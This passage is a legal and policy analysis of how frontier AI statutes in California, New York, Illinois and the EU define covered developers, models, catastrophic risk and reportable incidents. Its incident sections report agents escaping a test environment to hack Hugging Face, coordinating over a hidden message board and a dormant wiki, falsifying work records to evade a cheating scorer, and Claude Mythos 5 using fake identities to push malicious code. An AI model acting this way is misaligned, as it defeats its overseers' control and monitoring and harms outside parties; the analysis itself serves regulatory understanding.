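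The statute's test covers the preceding calendar year, which is easy to overlook. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* describes it as the preceding *fiscal* year. Many companies' fiscal years end in June or September, so their audited annual accounts won't contain the figure that the statute uses, and someone has to calculate it from quarterly results.

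Affiliates are harder to identify. The three laws define an affiliate as anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries, but none of these definitions explains "control". Steptoe thinks affiliates could include major investors. That would matter a lot, because many AI start-ups have a technology giant among their shareholders. A shareholder with most of the votes clearly has control, but one with 30% of the votes and two board seats might not. American banking law treats 25% of any class of voting shares as control. A drafter could settle most of these cases by choosing a percentage.

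### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws should cover large AI developers based on characteristics of the company, with little or no role for the properties of any one model. They compare frontier AI with banking, where regulators supervise the company because its products change quickly and a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators approve the product itself, since a drug changes very little after it ships.

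One of their arguments is that model-based triggers are poor proxies. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and programming but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities avoids this problem but gives developers a reason not to look for such capabilities, since finding one would impose new duties on them.

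Some risks also don't come from any single model. A company might let a rival state steal a secret training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might own a highly capable agent with no information about biological weapons and a weaker model with a great deal of it, and the danger might arise only when someone uses the two together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It would cover a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no sales, provided the laboratory met that spending threshold. It would also avoid the one-year delay in the revenue test. They expect such a trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than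 their models.

But the sample still relies on a vague description. "Covered" research means work on advanced models trained on "extensive, diverse datasets" to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is close to the definition of a foundation model. An examiner has to decide which spending fits that description. Suppose a company spends $1.1 billion on AI research, including $150 million on speech recognition. It is below the threshold if the speech work is separate, but above it if the same work helps its general model understand spoken questions. Accountants can make these allocations, but they will sometimes disagree. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the wording only as an illustration, and they suggest an alternative of counting only spending on compute, which would be easier to check.

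A company might also split its spending among several subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to disregard such arrangements, including the common-control tests in banking law. They add that so few companies are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. Their reply seems right for deliberate evasion, but less so for a genuine minority investor.

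The more serious objection is that a small company can build a dangerous model. DeepSeek estimated that renting the chips for the final training run of its highly capable V3 model would cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Its full research budget was certainly larger, but this still suggests that spending can be a weak guide to capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might spread well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer if that happens. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules because new risks would probably appear with them first.

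Their argument is convincing for duties that concern an organisation, such as security, governance and whistleblower protection, but much weaker as a reason to exempt everyone else. The state laws impose their main duties only on companies that meet both tests, so they miss a small company's dangerous model and a large company's model just below the 10^26 threshold. Even a large frontier developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models. A law that let either test alone trigger some duties would miss less. For example, high spending could trigger governance duties, while a dangerous capability could trigger testing duties for a company of any size.

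### Model, system and family

People in the field usually distinguish a model (the trained network) from a system (the product built around it). A system may include search tools, filters, memory and several models. California and New York blur this distinction by defining an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system".

Suppose a product sends each question to one of three networks, each trained separately with 4 × 10^25 operations. If the whole product is the "model", its total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations and it passes the threshold. If each network is a model, none passes. The second reading is better, because both statutes also refer to a frontier model's "combination with other software", which implies that the model is separate from the software around it. But a regulator worried about the product could reasonably argue for the first.

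In the EU, a model built into a system is still subject to the rules for models. A developer that puts its own model into a chatbot and offers the chatbot in the EU has also placed the model on the market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if an American developer supplies a model to a company in Brazil, and that company sells a product containing it in the EU, the American developer is normally the provider of the model. If the American developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the Brazilian company is the provider instead.

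Deciding what counts as one model is harder. The simplest definition, one set of weights, would make each small update a new model, because every round of training changes the weights. The Commission's definition is much broader. A model begins with the large initial training run, and everything the same provider later builds from that run is still the same model. A chat version, a programming version and a version with much more reinforcement learning would therefore be three stages of one model.

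Treating later versions as the same model makes sense under the European rules because developers must assess a model's risks throughout its life. Nobody needs to decide whether each update creates a new model. One weakness is that very different products can legally count as the same model. The guidelines also leave it unclear whether a distilled model with its own weights is a later stage of the model it was distilled from or a separate model.

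### When a changed model becomes a new one

The American state laws require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. None of the laws defines "substantially modified". Large frontier developers have to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so an examiner has neither a legal definition nor a published policy to compare their decisions with.

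Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the phrase "new model". A developer would instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models. It would also report between those dates if it made a major decision likely to increase capability substantially, whatever it called the result. This would end arguments about what a "new model" is, though people would still argue about what counts as "substantial".

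A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change. It does not use a numerical threshold when a company modifies its own model.

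For an original trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is:

(3.6 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

For a model with 400 billion parameters, the formula in the compute section converts this much compute to about 5 trillion tokens of further training. Few companies train someone else's model on anywhere near that many tokens, and the Commission says the rule is mainly for the future.

A modifier often doesn't know the original's training compute. If it can't estimate the figure either, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold:

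| Original model | Figure to divide by three | Threshold for the modifier |
|---|---|---|
| Compute known to be 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Compute unknown, model has systemic risk | 10^25 | About 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Compute unknown, any other general-purpose model | 10^23 | About 3.3 × 10^22 |

Because of the fallback, a company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the 3.6 × 10^25 model is below the threshold if it knows the original model's training compute and above it if it doesn't. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask the original developer for the figure, but the developer may have no reason to disclose it.

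A company that passes the threshold must document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

The bigger problem is that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. Someone who strips the safety training from an open model may need less than a thousandth of the original compute, yet could greatly increase the risk. That person could still count as a provider under the guidelines, since the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. On its question-and-answer page, the Commission is less careful and tells companies that they become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third. A modifier who relied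 on that page could fairly complain if the AI Office later took the broader view. A better rule would keep the number for ordinary changes and add that deliberately removing safeguards always makes the modifier a provider.

### Release and internal use

In California and New York, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count, and the Illinois bill adds research to that exception. An outside laboratory that spends a week testing a model for dangerous abilities is clearly within the exception. A "preview" for 10,000 paying customers who also send feedback probably isn't, but that depends on the preview's *primary* purpose, so an examiner would want to see the contracts and launch plans.

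The European equivalent is "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if the model is free. The Commission's examples include downloads, cloud services and mobile apps. Purely internal use also counts if the model is essential for providing a product or service to others or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU.

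Several duties in the state laws begin before deployment:

| Duty | When it begins | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| File a disclosure statement (New York and Illinois) | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | Large frontier developers |
| Publish and follow a framework | When the company qualifies, even if the model is still in training | Large frontier developers |
| Send summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Large frontier developers |
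| Report critical safety incidents | When one occurs, whether or not the model is public | All frontier developers |
| Publish a transparency report | Before or at deployment | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones |

Illinois delays its framework duty until 2028. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, according to the State Senate's text. The law also exempts accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research on AI.

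### A lab whose parent has the revenue

Suppose a laboratory has revenue of $40 million and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. A retail group with $12 billion in revenue owns 80% of the laboratory's voting shares. The group controls the laboratory and is therefore an affiliate. Its revenue counts towards the laboratory's, which makes the laboratory a large frontier developer. The examiner needs only the share register and the group's accounts.

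Suppose instead that the group bought its 80% in June 2027. The test is then whether the laboratory "together with its affiliates" had more than $500 million in revenue in 2026, when the two companies were unrelated. The more natural reading is to include the 2026 revenue of current affiliates, so the laboratory would become large on the day of the sale. It could argue that only companies that were affiliates in 2026 count, which would delay its duties until 2028. Adding the phrase "counting the revenue of every person who is an affiliate on the date in question" would settle the matter.

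If the group owned only 30%, the answer would depend on what "control" means, and the examiner might never see the evidence. The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a privately held company to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. That list would be very useful to the examiner, but only large frontier developers have to file it. A laboratory that decides its investor is not an affiliate files nothing, so the regulator doesn't get the list it could use to check that decision. Requiring every frontier developer to file would fix this with little added burden.

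If the laboratory gives its model to the parent's 100,000 employees, it has deployed the model only if the parent is a "third party", a term none of the laws defines.

### A start-up that fine-tunes an open model

A start-up downloads the 400-billion-parameter model, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and trains it further on 20 billion tokens of legal documents. This takes 6 × 400 billion × 20 billion, or 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about 0.13% of the original compute. That is far below the European threshold of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and also below the fallback figure, so the start-up is very unlikely to become the model's provider. In the United States, the original training and the fine-tuning together use less than 10^26 FLOP, so neither the original model nor the fine-tuned version is a frontier model.

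The American answer is less clear if the open model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train. The fine-tuned version is then probably a frontier model, since the total includes the original training run. In California and New York, the start-up is still not a frontier developer, because the definition covers only someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing, and the start-up used a tiny fraction of it. The Illinois bill lacks those words and covers anyone who "trains" a frontier model using enough computing power to meet the threshold. A court would probably still excuse the start-up, but its lawyers would have to argue from the purpose of the law, whereas in California they could rely on the text.

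### A model used only inside its developer

A large frontier developer might train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and let only its own staff use it, to write code and run experiments. Under California law, this internal use is not deployment, so the developer does not have to issue a transparency report. Its framework must still explain how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight. It must also send the state summaries of "any assessment" of those risks. The word "any" is a weak point because a developer that made no assessment in a quarter could say it had nothing to summarise. An examiner would then have to look for a breach of the framework.

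Under the European rules, the answer depends on what the staff do with the model. If they use it to screen job applicants in Paris, it affects people's rights, and the Commission would treat it as placed on the market. The Commission could also do so if the model writes much of the code for the company's public chatbot, because it could consider the model essential to a service for others. The company could reply that its engineers would manage without the model, but more slowly. An examiner would want to know how much of the code the model wrote and what happened on days when it was unavailable.

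The duties are lightest if the developer has no revenue. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors could run the same model internally for a year in California without writing a framework or submitting any summaries. It would have to report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules, but SB 53's civil penalties would not apply to it. A drafter could close much of this gap by requiring every frontier developer to file a confidential report once staff have used a model for, say, 30 days outside testing.

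## Definitions of catastrophic risk and reportable incidents

Whether a frontier developer has to report an event as a critical safety incident can depend on a second term, "catastrophic risk". An examiner can often establish the facts of an incident from logs and medical records because it has already happened, but a risk is a forecast, which is much harder to examine.

### Catastrophic risk, clause by clause

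In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two harms. The first is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the second is more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

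- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York uses the same wording, which IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, sets out in full.

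| Clause | What it turns on | Evidence an examiner would need |
|---|---|---|
| "Foreseeable" | Forecast, judged by what the developer could have known | Test results, internal warnings, published research |
| "Material" | Forecast, plus a judgment about how much risk matters | Estimates of probability and harm |
| "Materially contribute" | Causation | Comparisons of what people achieve with and without the model |
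| More than 50 people or $1 billion | Forecast beforehand, fact afterwards | Attack scenarios; later, medical records and insurance claims |
| "Single incident" | Fact, plus a judgment about where an incident ends | Timelines, and who or what was behind each event |
| Expert-level weapons assistance | Fact about what the model can do | Test answers and specialists' grades for them |
| No meaningful human oversight | Fact, plus a judgment about "meaningful" | Logs of what people approved, and when |
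| Evading control | Fact | Permissions, instructions and activity logs |
| Exclusions | Mostly fact | Public sources; government records |

SB 53 sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk. A court might borrow from securities law, where the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether a possible merger is material to investors depends on both its probability and its size. Under that test, a 0.1% chance of 10,000 deaths could be material even though a 0.1% chance of a small loss would not be. This would be a sensible reading of SB 53, but the text doesn't require it.

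"Materially contribute" requires a comparison with what would have happened without the model. Suppose researchers give two groups of novices a difficult laboratory task. In the group with only a search engine, 4% succeed, and in the group with the model, 6% do. The model has raised the success rate by half, but by only two percentage points, so examiners could reasonably disagree about whether its contribution is material.

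### Why an exact number leaves the forecast vague

The definition is less precise than the figure of 50 people makes it look. Suppose two experts estimate the yearly chance that someone uses a particular model to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people with a weapon. They multiply the expected number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds, and then by the chance that a successful attack harms that many people.

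| | Attempts per year | Attempt succeeds | More than 50 harmed | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.2 | 1% | 10% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Second expert | 0.2 | 20% | 50% | About 1 in 50 |

The experts agree on the threshold and the number of attempts, but their probability estimates differ by a factor of 100. If the legislature had set the threshold at 100 people instead of 50, the first expert's estimate might have fallen from 10% to 7%, a much smaller difference than the one between the experts. The threshold determines which outcomes count, but not how to estimate their probability or how probable they have to be.

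The casualty threshold is much easier to apply after an event, when an examiner can count the dead and injured. But SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury", so people could still dispute whether 49 deaths and two broken legs meet the threshold.

The $1 billion figure has a similar gap, because the law defines property as "tangible or intangible property" but doesn't mention lost income. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost companies an estimated $10 billion, much of it from interrupted business. An examiner would have to decide how much of a loss like that was damage to property.

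"Single incident" can be just as hard to apply. If a model helps ten unconnected criminals to poison six people each, 60 people are hurt, but probably in ten incidents. The number of incidents is less clear when a computer worm spreads through 300 hospitals over two months. Insurers had a similar dispute over whether the attacks on the two World Trade Center towers were one "occurrence" or two. In 2004, juries gave different answers for different insurers, depending on the wording of their policies.

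### The listed conduct and the exclusions

"Expert-level" could mean the level of a chemistry graduate or of someone who has worked on chemical weapons, so a drafter would need to name the comparison group.

The item on cyberattacks and crimes covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. If a gang uses a model to attack a power grid and approves each step, humans are overseeing the model. The attack could destroy $2 billion of equipment without fitting any of the three listed kinds of conduct, unless the model also evaded someone's control. The comparison with human crimes is also hard to apply, because theft and murder depend partly on what the person intended. The examiner has to imagine a human doing what the model did and decide what that human would have intended.

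SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has three exclusions. The first covers information that is publicly accessible in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. An examiner can search for such a source, but a model might combine facts from 40 papers and correct the user's mistakes, which no single source does. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. It is clear in principle, though a state examiner may be unable to see classified records. The third covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software without materially contributing to it. This exclusion seems redundant, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

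### Four kinds of critical safety incident

| Kind of incident | What it turns on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies out a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury | Fact, then causation | Access logs, and proof that links the weights to the injury |
| Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Fact, causation and an earlier forecast | Casualty and loss records, and what the developer could have foreseen |
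| "Loss of control" of a model causes death or bodily injury | Fact and causation | Activity logs, attempts to stop the model, medical records |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Fact and forecast | Transcripts, the design of any evaluation, risk estimates from before and after |

The fourth kind of incident excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Otherwise, a company that tested whether its model would deceive it might have to report every test in which the model did.

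Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the first three kinds all require actual harm, and that New York and Illinois define the term identically. If thieves copy a very dangerous model's weights, the developer has nothing to report until someone is hurt and evidence connects the injury to the theft. A loss of control that destroys $900 million of property but injures nobody also falls outside all three.

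For the second kind, Arnold and Llerena assume that the harm has to reach the full threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. That is the more natural reading, although someone could argue that a catastrophic risk has also materialized when a weapons attack has 30 victims. A company could also argue that a disaster nobody could have foreseen doesn't count, because a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable. A court would probably resist this, but a drafter could prevent the argument by listing the harm directly instead of referring back to the definition of a risk.

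Deception is the only kind of incident that can count before anyone is hurt or any property is lost, so it matters most for near misses. But an examiner has to find that every element of a complicated definition is met.

### The EU's "serious incident"

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
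- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is much wider than the American one for most kinds of harm, because one death is enough and an indirect cause counts. But it has no separate category for deception, so a model that deceives its developer without causing one of these results isn't covered. It also refers to an AI *system*, while the reporting duty for general-purpose AI applies to providers of *models*, so an examiner has to connect the two.

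The European Commission lists incident reporting among the duties of providers whose models pose systemic risk, and those reports go to the AI Office. Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some medical and hiring tools, to report incidents to national market surveillance authorities (DLA Piper, 2025). One event could involve both duties if a company built a high-risk product on a systemic-risk model.

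### Claude Mythos 5 and the open-source project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

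AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so this was not an escape from a closed environment. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone.

The first three kinds of critical safety incident clearly don't apply because nobody was hurt and nothing suggests that anyone stole weights. There was real deception, but it was aimed at the project's maintainers, and SB 53 covers only deception of the frontier developer (here, Anthropic) to subvert that developer's own controls or monitoring. The event therefore doesn't meet the definition, and there is no need to judge how much risk it revealed.

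This seems an odd place to draw the line. A model that lies to strangers to spread malicious code seems at least as worrying as one that hides a mistake from its developer. Replacing "the frontier developer" with "its developer, its user or an evaluator" still wouldn't cover the case, because the model tried to fool outsiders. The clause would have to include deception of anyone.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

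The other event began in OpenAI's test environment, which was supposed to keep models off the internet. OpenAI's technical report says agents got past those controls starting on 8 July while trying to solve a cybersecurity evaluation. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, and copied four private code repositories. The main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved.

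Again, nobody was injured and the known losses were far below $1 billion. Many people would call this a loss of control, but the state definition requires an injury, so only the deception clause could still apply.

When Arnold and Llerena applied that clause in July, they were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. At the end of August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research provided better evidence. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and 700 joined the attack. Some agents tried to falsify the records of their work. More than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately false outputs, although the false outputs that investigators saw were easy to notice.

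The agents' apparent motive complicates the legal question, because they mostly wanted to stop an automatic scorer from disqualifying them for cheating and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But the scorer and the records belonged to OpenAI, and SB 53 doesn't require a model to be targeting a human. Falsifying a developer's records is a fairly natural example of using deception against the developer to subvert its monitoring.

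| Element of the deception clause | Mythos 5 | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Model used deceptive techniques | Yes | Probably |
| Against its developer | No, against outsiders | Probably, through the developer's software and records |
| To subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | No | Probably |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | Probably, since the test was for hacking | Probably, for the same reason |
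| Demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Disputed |

Arnold and Llerena consider the last element the hardest to satisfy. The intrusion caused limited losses and fell far short of mass injury, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases its potential for harm. But the agents carried out an autonomous cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which appear in the definition of catastrophic risk. The event is good evidence that such conduct is more likely than people had thought. SB 53 doesn't set a baseline for measuring the increase, so two examiners with the same transcripts could reach opposite conclusions.

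Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson added that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Neither said which required element was missing, and Snow spoke more than two weeks before the evidence about falsified records came out. The office's conclusion is defensible, but the office should probably reconsider it. The Attorney General, who is investigating the hack, doesn't have to agree with it.

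The event is no easier to classify in Europe. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) labels it an incident that disrupted critical infrastructure. But software generated that label for a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the label isn't the OECD's official view. The AI Act also requires the disruption to be serious and irreversible. Copying four private repositories might be serious harm to property, depending on what was in them.

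OpenAI could also argue that the European duty didn't apply to its research prototype. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the duty applies once a provider has placed a model on the market. That argument wouldn't work for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had already released it, but investigators attributed only about 5% of the activity to that model.

European officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to Euronext. The Commission's information requests of late August went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). These requests don't show that the Commission considers either event a serious incident, since it can ask for information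 without one.

### When the reporting clock starts

| Rule | Deadline | Starts when |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that it has |
| California and New York, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the incident (New York) or that it poses this risk (California) |
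| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
| EU code of practice, which companies may sign | 5 days for cybersecurity breaches, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The provider learns of the model's involvement |

New York's final wording, quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, is better than the version in the governor's December 2025 signing memo. Under that memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72-hour reporting period started only when the developer had determined that an incident had occurred, so a company could have delayed its report by delaying its decision. Under the final law, the period also starts when the developer knows enough facts, even if it has not yet determined that an incident occurred.

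Neither state explains *whose* knowledge counts. This could change the deadline by weeks, as OpenAI's own dates show. Suppose the Hugging Face events were a critical safety incident and both laws had been in force:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff knew | California deadline | New York deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Suspicious internal traffic came from an evaluation, which staff allowed to continue | 12 July | 30 June |
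| 5 July | Someone or something had taken over an internal service | 20 July | 8 July |
| 19 July | There was more suspicious internal activity | 3 August | 22 July |
| 20 July | The activity was probably connected to Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |

OpenAI could say that the events of June and early July were separate from the intrusion. It also reports that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the agents' message board at the time. An examiner who treated everything as one incident, and counted what the on-call staff knew, could conclude that California's reporting deadline fell before the intrusion ended. A drafter could reduce the uncertainty by starting the reporting period when any employee or contractor responsible for security, testing or monitoring learns the relevant facts.

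A more basic flaw in the 24-hour rule is that it applies only to a *critical safety incident* that poses an imminent danger, and most kinds of critical safety incident require an injury first. If a developer learns that thieves have its weights and plan to use them in an attack tomorrow, the theft is not yet a critical safety incident, so the 24-hour rule doesn't apply. Other laws might require a warning, and most companies would surely call the police anyway, but an emergency deadline should cover this case.

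Reporting deadlines that start on discovery also give more time to companies that don't look for incidents. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in the summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to KQED.

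A third event shows the same weakness. For two months, OpenAI agents used a dormant German wiki to pass messages to each other, leaving about 18,000 posts, until outside researchers noticed. OpenAI later filed an incident report with the European Commission. The Commission confirmed the filing to Reuters but wouldn't say when it received the report, according to TNW. Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the "undue delay" standard.

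### What the published figures show

No official count of reports under these laws is available yet. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined figures every year from 1 January 2027. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

Unofficial figures measure different things. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic reported three cases of unauthorised access on 30 July, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A later Anthropic review, in which Claude examined 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, found four cases and nothing else as serious. These counts depend heavily on how hard people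 look for incidents, and few of the cases would meet the state definition.

A low official figure could therefore mean that serious incidents are rare, that the definition excludes most of them, or that companies aren't complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The annual report would be more useful if it also gave the number of reports that the office decided were not critical safety incidents.

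### Narrow terms or wider ones

A narrow definition keeps reports rare enough for a small office to treat each one as urgent. It also fits what the legislature wanted, since a California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch" law. A large developer that can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report needs to know what to report, and it may send everything if the definition is vague.

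New York's original law defined reportable incidents broadly. It covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. National Law Review also lists theft of weights, critical failures of controls and unauthorised use of a model. The Hugging Face intrusion would very probably have counted. But METR found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests, and a cautious company might have felt obliged to report thousands of similar episodes.

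Arnold and Llerena argue for broader definitions because a report should help the government find out how serious an event was. The deception clause instead requires a company to establish deception and increased catastrophic risk before it has to report. They would include stolen weights and loss of control even without harm, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. They also note that a report takes very little work. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) similarly concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

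OpenAI now wants California to widen the law. Its proposal, reported in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This description closely matches the Hugging Face intrusion but fits the Mythos 5 case less well, because the agent there was trying to persuade a person to accept bad code.

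The proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act would lower the harm thresholds to ten deaths or $100 million and include models that hide their actions from monitoring, but only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. On its natural reading, that exception would exclude both July events, however much harm they had caused. Excluding tests designed to provoke a behaviour makes sense, but the exclusion should end when the behaviour affects someone outside the test.

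The case for wider terms is stronger, provided they describe things an examiner can observe. American aircraft operators, for example, must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of certain events, such as an in-flight fire or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. They don't have to estimate whether the event made a future crash more likely. An AI rule could similarly require a short notice within 72 hours if a model enters another organisation's computers without permission, someone copies its weights without permission, or the model tries to deceive a person outside a test whose participants have agreed to take part. The Hugging Face case would meet the first condition and the Mythos 5 case the last. The company could then have 30 days to read the transcripts and send a fuller report with its assessment of the risk.

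## Terms that the developer defines or applies to itself

State legislatures defined "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", though these definitions can be hard to apply. Frontier AI laws also depend on terms that each company defines for itself, such as how capable its model must be before it considers the model dangerous.

### How a company's promises become enforceable

The law lists the subjects that a document must cover. The company decides what to write about each one, including where to set its thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. Once the company publishes the document, the law requires the company to follow it. An examiner who suspects a violation therefore has to begin by interpreting what the company wrote.

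American consumer law has long worked in a similar way. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, but the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice. In 2014 it brought a case against Snapchat, partly because the company had told users their messages would disappear even though recipients could easily save them. The commission would have had a weaker case if Snapchat had promised less.

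AI developers were writing safety policies before any law required them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. The companies could change or reinterpret these policies without legal consequences, but California has now made such policies binding.

### What California requires in a framework

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. According to the text in AGORA, the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

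- using national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- reducing the risks that its assessments find
- reviewing assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using outside assessors
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
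- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that staff carry out the framework
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

The law requires the developer only to describe its approach and sets no minimum standard. A developer that wrote "we consult outside experts where appropriate" would probably satisfy the item on outside assessors. The developer must also define thresholds, but it can set them very high.

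A developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the rule leaves unclear when the change takes effect. Suppose a developer drops a safeguard on 1 March, releases a model without it on 2 March and publishes the change on 31 March. On the release date, its website still showed the old promise. The developer could argue, with some support from the text, that the new version already applied. A drafter could prevent this by providing that a change takes effect only when the developer publishes it.

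SB 53 separately forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework. An exception covers statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception doesn't apply to the duty to comply, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework may have an excuse for saying it complied, but not for failing to comply.

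### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

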